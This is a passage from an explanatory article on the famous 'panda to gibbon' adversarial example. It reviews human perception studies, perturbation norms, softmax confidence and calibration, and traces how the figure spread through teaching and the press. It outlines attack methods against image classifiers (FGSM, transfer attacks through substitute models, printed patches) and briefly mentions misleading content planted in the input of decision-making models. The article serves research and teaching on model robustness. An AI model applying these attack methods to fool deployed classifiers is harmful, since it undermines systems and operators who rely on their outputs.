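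Thirty-eight people took part, each seated 61 centimetres from a screen. They saw a picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns to interrupt further visual processing. They then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Some pictures were clean, some carried a perturbation designed to make networks give the wrong one of the two answers, and some carried the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. Turning it over keeps the individual changes but breaks their alignment with the picture, so the third set shows how many errors are due to the mere presence of speckle.

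Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, the first version of the paper, counted how many people did worse on the adversarial images:

| Choice | People tested | Worse than on clean images | Worse than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

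Most people were affected, but not by much. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, probably based on the same data rather than a replication. On average, the adversarial images caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the upside-down control. Networks were affected far more. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time on two networks that had played no part in designing the perturbations, while the upside-down versions succeeded at most 1.5 percent of the time.

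People might have made extra errors simply because the perturbation made the pictures harder to recognise. To test whether it also pushed them towards a particular answer, Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane so that networks would classify it as a dog, then made people choose between cat and dog. The perturbation was slightly stronger in these trials, at 40 levels. In all three groups of images, people chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, a statistically significant difference from chance. This is the study's best evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns.

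The effect mostly depended on the very short viewing time. When people could look for longer, the true subject of most pictures was obvious. The first version of the paper includes one exception, a cat altered to look like a dog, which remains convincing after a long look. The researchers were unsure whether such a picture still objectively shows a cat. They added "Time-Limited" to the title of the final version, which describes the result more accurately.

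Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the cat and dog task with no time limit. People got 13.5 percent of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9 percent of the controls. The researchers acknowledged that a perturbation this strong may cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which could account for some of the original effect.

### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out which wrong label a network had given. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most of the experiments, they told participants about a machine that sometimes "gives surprising answers" and asked them to guess its answer.

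The first experiment used 48 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had made in 2014. Participants chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. The task was harder, but 91 percent of participants still tended to prefer the network's first choice. The remaining experiments included images that looked like television static, the altered digits from 2015, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. In every experiment, more than 80 percent of participants did better than chance.

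That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two of the experiments offered 48 labels, so random guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time. Someone could do better than that and still mislabel most of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. They thought that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. In five new experiments, they varied the images, the available answers, the method of attack and the data used to train the network. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled these factors.

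Zhou and Firestone did not extend their conclusion to the panda. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from, but they thought this reveals little about how people recognise animals. A network receives the exact numbers that make up the image, whereas a person sees it on a screen, and a change like the panda's is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. People might resist the perturbation only because the screen doesn't show it.

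This is a fair objection to using the panda as evidence of a deep difference between human and machine vision, but it can't explain everything. Even with an epsilon of 16 levels, which is easy to see, participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made relatively few errors when asked directly what a picture showed. Unlike networks, people evidently ignore much of what they can see in these perturbations.

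### Subtle changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes could influence people at all. They used an epsilon of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and had to pick the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

They ran three main experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people. In the first, the photograph showed a cat, and the perturbations made one copy more cat-like to a network and the other less cat-like. The second used a photograph of something else, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other carrying the same perturbation flipped left to right. In the third, the two copies were altered towards two different wrong labels, such as "sheep" and "chair".

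In each experiment, people chose the copy that the networks favoured more often than chance, by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points. The bias increased with epsilon but was already reliable at an epsilon of 2 levels. At that strength, participants in the third experiment made the predicted choice on 52 percent of trials, while a network not used to design the perturbations made it on 85.3 percent.

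Veerabadran and colleagues discuss a weakness in each experiment. A perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or people might choose whichever copy looked more distorted. The third experiment is the most convincing because participants answered two different questions about the same pair of copies, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures would not produce that pattern. However, deciding which of two omelettes looks more like a cat can be an odd task, which may have added noise to the answers.

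For naming objects, these results don't overturn what Goodfellow wrote in 2015. People with time to look nearly always name the object correctly, and a shift from 50 to 52 percent in a forced choice is far smaller than the network's change from "panda" to "gibbon". But he was wrong if he meant that such perturbations have no effect on people. The panda's perturbation has not been tested for such an effect, because even 2 levels is more than twice its size.

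### Why a small number is a poor measure of visibility

The change that makes an image adversarial can be visible, though the panda has led many people to think it must be invisible by definition. Elsayed and colleagues describe this as a common misunderstanding. If the change had to be imperceptible, an adversarial example for people would be a contradiction, since changing what a person takes an image to be means changing what that person perceives. They also point out that in written text even a change to one character is visible. The noise patches that Zhou and Firestone tested are visible too, as are many printed attacks on cameras.

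Researchers still need some rule for how much an attacker may change an image, and they often use the max norm, the measure used for the panda. It is easy to calculate and makes results comparable. A small enough max norm also guarantees that the change is invisible, because the screen cannot display it. Above that point, the max norm is a poor guide to visibility because it ignores how many values change, where they are and what pattern they form.

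The max norm can greatly exaggerate how visible a change is. Turning one black pixel white in an image of 50,176 pixels gives the highest possible value, though few people would notice. Moving the whole panda one pixel to the left would also give a very high value, because some pixels would switch from black fur to white, yet the picture would look the same.

The max norm can also be the same for changes that look different. Brightening an entire photograph by 8 levels gives the same value as adding an adversarial speckle of 8 levels. Most people would probably accept the brighter photograph as normal, but Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted such adversarial perturbations more than 80 percent of the time. Visibility also depends on the content of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often made use of dark areas, where a small change can look larger.

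Using a different norm would not necessarily help. In their second experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared a perturbation with its mirror image. The two contain the same changes in different places, so they score the same on any measure that depends only on the sizes of the changes. In a separate control experiment, the version aligned with the picture looked more distorted to people. In another experiment, the researchers compared perturbations from two kinds of network, all at 16 levels. One kind produced changes that followed the edges of objects more closely, and people more often picked those images as resembling the intended wrong label.

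These differences matter when reading research on defences, which typically tests networks at an epsilon of 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka argue that perturbations of this size may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. They consider changes of 1 or 2 levels more dangerous where a human operator is supposed to catch a system's mistakes, because the operator would see no reason to suspect the image. The panda's perturbation is within or just below this range of 1 to 2 levels.

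## What does 99.3 percent confidence mean?

GoogLeNet gave the clean photograph 57.7 percent for "panda" and the altered one 99.3 percent for "gibbon". In a narrow sense, the network was more certain of its mistake than of the right answer. But its last step can turn modest differences between the labels' scores into very large differences in percentage, and the 99.3 percent also depends on how much the method changed the image.

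### From scores to percentages

Before it gives any percentages, GoogLeNet computes a score for each label, which can be any number, positive or negative. The last step, softmax, converts the scores into shares:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*).

Here *zₖ* is the score for label *k*, *pₖ* is its share, and the sum runs over all the labels. Because of the exponential, each extra point of score multiplies a label's term in the sum by about 2.7.

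In an invented example, suppose a classifier has only three labels, and a perturbation lowers the score for "panda" by 4 points and raises the score for "gibbon" by 4.

| Label | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 5 | 66.5% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Gibbon | 4 | 24.5% | 8 | 99.2% |
| Sloth bear | 3 | 9.0% | 3 | 0.7% |

Half the change, 2 points each way, would have given "gibbon" 90.9 percent. The second half adds only about 8 percentage points, because the same change in points raises a share less as the share approaches 100 percent.

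Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to all three leaves the shares unchanged. A high share therefore means that one label scored well above the others, but the image may still be a poor match for that label.

### The figure in log-odds

Log-odds avoid the bunching of probabilities near 0 and 100 percent. A label with probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) against all the other labels combined, so zero means even odds.

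| Image | Label | Share | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | Panda | 57.7% | 1.4 to 1 on | 0.3 |
| Speckle | Nematode | 8.2% | 11 to 1 against | −2.4 |
| Altered photograph | Gibbon | 99.3% | 142 to 1 on | 5.0 |

The network's starting confidence in "panda" was a modest 57.7 percent, only a little more than the other 999 labels combined. The remaining 42.3 percent could have belonged almost entirely to one label or been spread thinly over all of them, so the lead in score over the runner-up could have been anything from 0.3 to 7.2 points. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figure whether this photograph was unusually easy to fool the network with.

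Each percentage measures how strongly the network favors one label over the others for a single image, so the higher number doesn't mean that the altered picture resembles a gibbon more than the clean one resembles a panda. The figure also doesn't show that networks generally assign higher confidence to their errors than to their correct answers. If it had used a clean photograph classified with 99.9 percent confidence, it would have given the opposite impression.

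### Why the method overshoots

If the 2013 search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label worked perfectly, it would stop just after the new label overtook the old one. The two labels would then have almost equal confidence scores, so neither could be much above 50 percent.

FGSM takes a step of fixed size, so it can go past the point where the label changes. The scores change almost linearly along the step, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with a handwritten digit. Once a wrong label's score passes the right one's, its lead keeps growing at about the same rate, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability near 100 percent.

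A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the step applied to the panda may have been unnecessary to change the label. It assumes that "gibbon" started at 1 percent, a figure the paper does not give, and that the gap between the two scores changed in a straight line. "Gibbon" would then have started about 4.1 points behind "panda". It finished at least 5.0 points ahead, so it would have taken the lead before the halfway point, at an epsilon of about .003 or less. The rest of the step only raised its confidence, and a different epsilon would have given a different percentage for the same panda.

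### Confidence in other mistakes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports average confidence across whole test sets. When the maxout network misclassified an altered MNIST digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 97.6 percent. A convolutional maxout network averaged 96.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The shallow softmax classifier averaged only 79.3 percent, although it got more of the digits wrong than the maxout network did. These averages come from much larger perturbations than the panda's, which can push an image further past the decision boundary.

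Goodfellow and colleagues also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to the same epsilon, but this did not help. The networks still misclassified 86.2 percent of the adversarial examples with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with the other, and their average confidence in those errors was 97.3 and 97.8 percent, respectively.

The RBF network was an exception. It was wrong on 55.4 percent of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. Softmax could not have produced such a low figure, because the leading label among ten must have at least 10 percent. An RBF network of this kind gives each label a separate probability, and these need not add up to 100 percent, so it can in effect reject every label when an input is far from all its stored patterns. Ignoring answers with very low confidence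 would have removed most of the RBF network's errors but few of the maxout network's.

### "Nematode" and other names for noise

GoogLeNet assigns a label to every image, even pure speckle. "Nematode" ranked first for the speckle, but with odds of 11 to 1 against it, it was a very weak answer. The label played no part in making the altered photograph, so it is a mistake to read the figure as "panda plus nematode equals gibbon."

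Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the classifier's categories. In a test described in an appendix, they fed random noise to several classifiers, using 10,000 samples for the MNIST models and 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 model. They counted an error whenever a model gave any label more than 50 percent confidence.

| Classifier | Training images | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
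|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per label | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

By this standard, "nematode" at 8.2 percent is not an error, though GoogLeNet divides 100 percent among 1,000 labels rather than ten. The MNIST noise was also unlike any real scan. It came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its values were outside the range of an MNIST pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that nearly linear models give more extreme answers the further an input is from the training data, and these inputs were very far from it.

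Some wrong labels were much more common than others. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST noise, 45.3 percent were labeled 5 and none were labeled 8. On CIFAR-10, almost half were labeled frog, and none were labeled aeroplane, car, horse, ship or truck. GoogLeNet may also have default labels for noise, in which case we can infer little about this particular speckle from the label "nematode".

High confidence in noise was harder to get on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues made their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in a label. When it changed each pixel independently, the images looked like static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59 percent, although images for 45 labels reached at least 99 percent. When the algorithm built images from regular patterns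 instead, the median reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images included details typical of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining the ImageNet network with an extra label for "fooling images" and 9,000 examples of them. The median confidence for newly bred images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the retrained network also gave the extra label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It seems to have learned the style of the images more than the absence of an object. On MNIST, the same method failed even after 15 rounds of retraining. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on random noise, but it still failed when they added a single gradient step to the noise.

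An extra label of this kind would not obviously have protected GoogLeNet from the altered panda, which still shows an animal on the list.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. To measure the mismatch, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

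ECE = Σₘ (|*Bₘ*| / *n*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|.

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total across all bins, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. An ECE of 5 percent means confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average.

LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53 percent. Two ImageNet networks had ECEs of 5.48 and 6.28 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident, but they did not claim to have proved that this is the cause.

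Their fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number *T* before the softmax step. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In the three-label example above, a *T* of 2 would lower the altered image's "gibbon" share from 99.2 to 89.9 percent. With *T* chosen on a separate set of images, temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors of the two ImageNet networks to below 2 percent. Guo and colleagues did not test GoogLeNet, so we can't tell from their results how often it was right about ordinary photographs when its confidence was 99.3 percent.

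Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer ImageNet models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percent. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8 percent. The newer models' calibration improved when the researchers corrupted the images with, for example, blur or noise.

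That improvement is partly accidental, because corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and in an underconfident model the two errors partly cancel. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already described this effect. It found that once temperature scaling had removed the initial bias, corruption made calibration worse for every model tested.

Many current systems can also state their confidence in words, which is a different quantity from a softmax share. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and found that most were overconfident, often with an ECE above 25 percent. Models trained to reason about images did better. *VL-Calibration* (2026) manually reviewed 1,000 answers and traced most of the confident errors to visual details that the model had misread or that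 did not exist.

Accurate language models are not necessarily well calibrated either. Of the 15 that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Five scored worse than a system that guesses among four answers and always states 25 percent confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* also records stated confidence, on 2,500 difficult academic questions, 14 percent of which include an image. In late November 2026, the leading model answered 54.8 percent correctly and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The second-place model answered 46.5 percent correctly, with a calibration error of 20 points. When the test first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points.

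None of these figures measures how a model behaves under attack. Calibration is an average over a particular set of inputs, and an attacker supplies different ones, chosen because the model gets them wrong. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, with 7 errors in every 1,000 answers given at 99.3 percent confidence, and still give a wrong answer at 99.3 percent confidence for every adversarial example. The maxout network of 2014 came close to this. It classified only 10.6 percent of the altered digits correctly, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 76 percentage points.

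*CalCErt* (2026), which deals with medical images, notes that existing methods guarantee no limit on how far calibration can deteriorate under such perturbations, and proposes a way to calculate limits. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) measured the deterioration in models that choose between actions, after an attacker had planted misleading content in their input. All four set-ups had an ECE below 4 percent on clean inputs, and both kinds of attack raised it in every set-up. Accepting only high-confidence answers led to more rejections but did not reliably remove the wrong answers.

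## How did the picture spread through papers, talks and teaching?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote only one short sentence about the panda figure in the body of their paper, but others gave it much more prominence. A student at Toronto put it on a slide in 2015, a major textbook printed it in 2016, and by the end of 2018 an official at the US Defense Department's research agency and a radiology journal had also used it. They used it for different purposes, and most reproduced only part of it.

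### A student talk and a textbook

The Toronto student was Neill Patterson, who wrote epsilon as 0.07 instead of .007. His slides, *Adversarial Examples*, were meant to cover the subject "in 15 minutes or less". He showed the figure as a sum, with the first panda plus the speckle equal to the second panda, and he rounded the percentages and left the speckle unlabeled. He used the panda again to explain the direction of the FGSM step, on a slide that lists "vulture", "house" and "truck" alongside "panda". In his live demonstration, he seems to have made a network classify a photograph of Sanja Fidler, a computer vision researcher at Toronto, as a "fiddler crab".

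Most of the talk was about training. Patterson reported the gains on MNIST and advised using a larger network and deciding when to stop training based only on the error on adversarial examples. His slide on the mathematical properties of adversarial examples read "Ain't nobody got time for that". Within about a year of the paper's publication, he was teaching with the picture but leaving out the paper's central claim, the argument about weighted sums that explained it.

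Goodfellow reprinted the figure in *Deep Learning* (2016), the textbook he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Chapter 7, *Regularization for Deep Learning*, shows all three panels with the formula, labels and exact percentages. The caption is nearly the same as the original, but it drops the word "fast" from the description of the method. It also omits the sentence relating epsilon to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so readers see the factor .007 without learning what it measures.

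The chapter presents the panda as part of a lesson on making networks more accurate. Goodfellow's slides for the same chapter, *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2016), define regularization as any change to a learning algorithm that is meant to reduce its errors on new data but not on its training data. Adversarial training is one such change. The textbook briefly repeats the weighted-sum argument and adds that training on adversarial examples pushes the network to keep its answer steady when a training image changes slightly.

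The chapter then extends the idea to images without labels. The network assigns a label, an attack searches for a small change to the image that would alter that label, and the network is trained to give both versions the same label. The textbook mentions computer security only to place it outside the chapter's scope. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had called linearity "the primary cause" of adversarial examples, while the textbook, slightly more cautiously, calls it one of the primary causes.

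### Goodfellow's slides in other people's courses

Goodfellow also lectured at a summer school in Montreal in August 2015 and later at several universities. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow 2016), a guest lecture at Berkeley on 5 October, included a short timeline that starts with attacks on spam filters in 2004, continues with two papers from 2013, one of them the ostrich paper, and ends with the panda paper of 2014 as a "cheap, closed form attack". The text of the slides mentions neither a panda nor a gibbon, so the slides are better evidence for how he taught the subject than for his use of the figure. He covered the linear explanation, transfer, practical attacks and many failed defences, and ended with CleverHans, a free software library for testing models against such attacks.

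Goodfellow gave a lecture with the same title at Stanford on 30 May 2017. The slides for Goodfellow (2017), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, still carry the footer "Goodfellow 2016", so he was evidently reusing his own material. Arulraj (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, a lecture at Georgia Tech, credited his slides to a lecture by Goodfellow, and his outline lists the same five questions as the Berkeley outline in almost the same words. At Toronto, Guerzhoy (2023), in *Generalization and Adversarial Examples*, credited slides by Goodfellow and Sergey Levine. He kept a comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. A teacher who signed as "m.n." also adapted the textbook's chapter 7 slides for another course.

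This kind of copying explains why courses in different places cover the same steps in the same order. An undated lecture hosted by IN2P3, the French national institute for nuclear and particle physics, shows the ostriches of 2013 first, then introduces FGSM as "even simpler" and presents the panda as its result. A slide headed "Not just for neural networks" follows, with a list that begins like the one Goodfellow showed at Berkeley. The lecturer seems to have made a mistake in the formula. The ostrich slide uses *y*′ for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and the next slide appears to add the gradient for *y*′ to the image, which would make that label less likely.

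Some teachers took their pictures from blogs and software pages. Fleck's *Neural Nets 5*, lecture notes for an AI course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2020, shows the panda first and then the ostriches. Fleck credited the ostriches, and perhaps the panda too, to a blog by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The panda is the mild opening example, and the notes go on to a printed pattern that hides a person from a detector and another that makes a network mistake a banana for a toaster. Fleck described the panda in the same words a year later.

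At Northwestern University in spring 2022, Bryan Pardo and Patrick O'Reilly used two different panda pictures in their slides, *Adversarial Examples*. They opened with a pair of images that a network had labelled "panda" and "bucket", and asked the class which was which. The pair came from a web page about AdverTorch, a software tool for running attacks and defences. Later they showed the 2014 figure under the heading "Yes, it's just that easy". The diagram just before it shows a network that still answers "panda" after the first few perturbations and answers "gibbon" after the last. This is a search with several attempts, whereas the 2014 image was made in one step.

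### Surveys and specialist reviews

Survey articles used the figure mainly to illustrate a method. The survey *Adversarial Examples*, which Xiaoyong Yuan and colleagues first released in 2017, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, whether the attacker chooses which wrong label the network gives, and how many steps the attack takes. Its first figure is the panda, which illustrates FGSM. The next two figures show the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues and an example of a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many photographs. The panda's caption labels the middle panel only "the perturbation" and gives no percentages, so a reader could easily assume the speckle is shown at its true strength.

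Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) used the figure for two purposes in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. The introduction refers to it as an example of images that look almost unchanged but still mislead a classifier, shortly after describing a hypothetical car that fails to recognise a stop sign. In the methods section, the figure accompanies the formula for FGSM. A reader who meets the panda through the introduction will probably take it as a warning about cars, although the figure involves no camera or road. Both surveys credit the 2014 paper directly, so neither seems to have copied the figure from another survey.

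*When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a summary of several papers, mistakenly puts the panda images under the title of a different paper, on black-box attacks. It shows the clean photograph as "a panda" and the altered one as "obviously a gibbon". In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but the panda was altered with FGSM, which needs the model's internal values. The summary also gives the confidence in "panda" as 59.7 percent instead of 57.7, evidently a copying error.

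*Convolutional neural networks*, a 2018 review of image-recognition networks and their use in radiology, reprinted the figure with permission for an audience of physicians. Its caption describes the speckle as "carefully constructed noise", which is more accurate than calling it random, but does not mention that the middle panel is magnified. Because the example was a single photograph of an animal, it gave radiologists at most a reason to ask whether scans had the same weakness, not evidence that they did.

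### DARPA's three waves

John Launchbury, who directed the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave a talk on the state of AI that divided the field into three waves: rules written by experts, statistical learning, and a future wave of systems that build models to explain what they observe. His written account, Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, uses the panda as an example of what is wrong with the second wave. On 22 February 2017, Lifeboat Foundation's blog post *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* announced the talk's video and slides.

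The panda was the second of three failures that Launchbury described. The first was a program that captioned a picture "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which he said no human would ever say. The third was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive after people on Twitter deliberately sent it offensive messages. Launchbury explained the panda without a formula and without naming GoogLeNet or the researchers. He did say that an engineer had worked out the distortion from the system's own calculations, a condition that many copies of the figure leave out.

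Launchbury concluded that second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". The baseball-bat caption supports this directly, because nobody had tampered with the picture. The panda supports the narrower claim in Launchbury's caption, that someone can exploit the flaws of such systems. It does not show how often they fail when nobody is trying to make them fail, or that his third wave would do better, since no third-wave system had faced the same test.

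DARPA did not always use the panda to convey its message. Prabhakar, then the agency's director, presented the same three waves in *Powerful But Limited*. Her slides include the baseball bat and Tay, but their text does not mention a panda.

### From figure to catchphrase

By 2018, a speaker could refer to the panda without showing or explaining it. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, gave the opening keynote at a workshop on computer attacks in Baltimore on 13 August. His abstract (Evans, 2018) ends with the hope of helping people survive in a world overrun by, among other things, "gibbon-impersonating pandas", a joke he must have expected his audience of security specialists to understand.

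In the same year, Glickman and Protopapas used the labels as stock examples in *Adversarial Neural Networks*, a lecture for a Harvard data science course. Their diagrams show how to attack a model without seeing inside it. The attacker sends it pictures, trains a second model to give the same answers, and then uses gradients to attack the second model, relying on the attack to transfer to the first. The answers in the diagrams are "Panda" and "Gibbon", from the 2014 figure, and "Ostrich", from the 2013 one, although neither figure came from this type of attack. The lecturers took some of their material from presentations by four people at Harvard and one at Google Brain, so the labels may have passed through several hands.

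*Attacking Neural Networks*, a tutorial for a spring 2019 course at Southern Methodist University, refers to the "famous panda image" less than five years after the figure first appeared. The same slide describes FGSM as "often not very successful", which is unusual because other teachers used the picture to show how easy the attack was. The tutorial cites the survey by Yuan and colleagues, a clear case of material passing from a survey into a classroom.

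Later uses of the figure often relied on readers enjoying its strange labels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), summarizing the 2014 paper, called the figure "amusing" and asked whether "panda" plus "nematode" really makes "gibbon", answering "Unlikely". In *Adversarial Approaches are Even More Stark*, Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022) told students in an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois that results of this kind are "even more bizarre, as illustrated by this … gibbon", without pointing out that the animal was a panda.

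Two years later, an interactive beginner's guide was named after the two labels, *Panda or Gibbon?* (2024). The guide teaches FGSM with a newer network, ResNet-34, and lets readers compare an ordinary version with an adversarially trained one. Specialists still use the panda too. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, the theoretical paper of 2026, introduces its subject with one.

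### What the copies kept

Captions and slide text vary in how much of the original they include. The table gives the percentages stated in words for each of the three panels.

| Year | Where | Clean panda | Speckle | Altered panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | 57.7 | 8.2 | 99.3 |
| 2015 | Patterson, *Adversarial Examples* | 58 | – | 99 |
| 2016 | Textbook, *Regularization for Deep Learning* | 57.7 | 8.2 | 99.3 |
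| 2017 | Launchbury, in Technica Curiosa | – | – | 99 |
| 2017 | *When DNNs go wrong* | 59.7 | – | 99.3 |
| 2018 | Radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks* | 57.7 | – | 99.3 |
| 2024 | Course slides, USC | 58 | 8 | 99 |

Papers, talks and courses that use the picture always give the network's confidence in "gibbon", but they usually leave out the 8.2 percent confidence with which it labeled the speckle "nematode". That omission does little harm. Omitting the 57.7 percent confidence in "panda" matters more, because a reader who sees only the 99 percent for "gibbon" cannot tell that the network's confidence in "panda" was much lower.

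The last row comes from a machine learning course at the University of Southern California (USC). Its slides use the figure to set out the rules of an attack before describing any method. The attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by at most epsilon, can read the model's internal values, and succeeds if the model makes any error. This is one of the more careful uses of the picture, because students learn what the attacker needed as well as the result.

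The layout has also spread without the panda. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, notes on a Stanford course, shows a cat, some noise and an apparently identical cat that a network confidently labels "iguana". The notes state that the noise is amplified for display. Their formula also includes a target label, so the attacker chooses "iguana" in advance, whereas nobody chose "gibbon" in the panda example.

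The 2014 paper's citation count doesn't measure how often its picture was used. Researchers cite the paper for FGSM, for adversarial training or for the linear explanation, often without printing the panda. Citation indexes mostly leave out lecture slides and talks, so they miss many of the classrooms where students first saw the picture. They also miss uses like Evans's, who repeated the joke in his abstract without citing anything.

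## How did the picture reach the press and the public, and what changed in the retelling?

Outside universities, the panda image spread mainly through technology sites, magazines, company blogs and study guides. Writers nearly always mentioned the two animals and how faint the change to the image was, but they often dropped or altered other details. Some of their alterations are harmless, but others mislead readers about how the attack worked. Examples from daily newspapers are hard to find, and few large magazines seem to have printed the figure.

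### The first popular accounts

Goodfellow wrote one of the earliest retellings himself. Zachary Lipton had published a post called *Deep Learning's Deep Flaws* on KDnuggets, a site for data scientists, and Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion in the comments. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, asked Goodfellow to expand on his comments. In the resulting 2015 article, Goodfellow wrote that mistakes like the panda's misclassification had "captured the public imagination" and that misconceptions had spread in the excitement.

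He printed the three panels with the percentages rounded to 60 and 99. He called the speckle a "tiny adversarial perturbation" and left out the word "nematode" and the factor .007. He then corrected eight myths. Some were specialists' mistakes, such as the belief that standard regularization would solve the problem. Others were more widespread, such as the belief that deep learning was unusually vulnerable. He replied that his team had fooled every kind of model it had tested, including nearest neighbour, a simple method that compares a new input with stored examples. He accepted that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, but thought they still mattered because training on them can make a model more accurate and because systems such as spam filters have real adversaries.

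In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a blog post from about the same time, Karpathy also complained of "confusion among laymen". He stressed that the weakness was not limited to deep learning or to images. He suggested that researchers had reported it mostly for image networks partly because pictures are fun to look at.

A programmer who worked in machine learning repeated the experiment. Code Words' *Neural networks are magical* gives the full account, with code, and jvns.ca's *How to trick a neural network* announced it on 24 December 2015. The programmer downloaded GoogLeNet and a different photograph of a panda, which the network labelled "panda" with 99.57 percent confidence. Altering the image in a hundred small steps changed the label to "vulture". A single step using only the signs of the gradient, as in the 2014 method, changed it to "weasel" instead.

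The author also reported two unexpected results. First, every attempt to get the network to label a photograph of a dog as a tennis ball failed, producing only other kinds of dog. Jeff Dean, a researcher at Google, suggested that the network had been trained on far more dogs than pandas. Second, adding the perturbation raised the network's confidence in the panda label, while subtracting it produced the weasel label. The author could not explain this, but the published code probably does, because it calculates the gradient of the label's probability, which points the opposite way from the gradient of the error.

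### From pandas to cars

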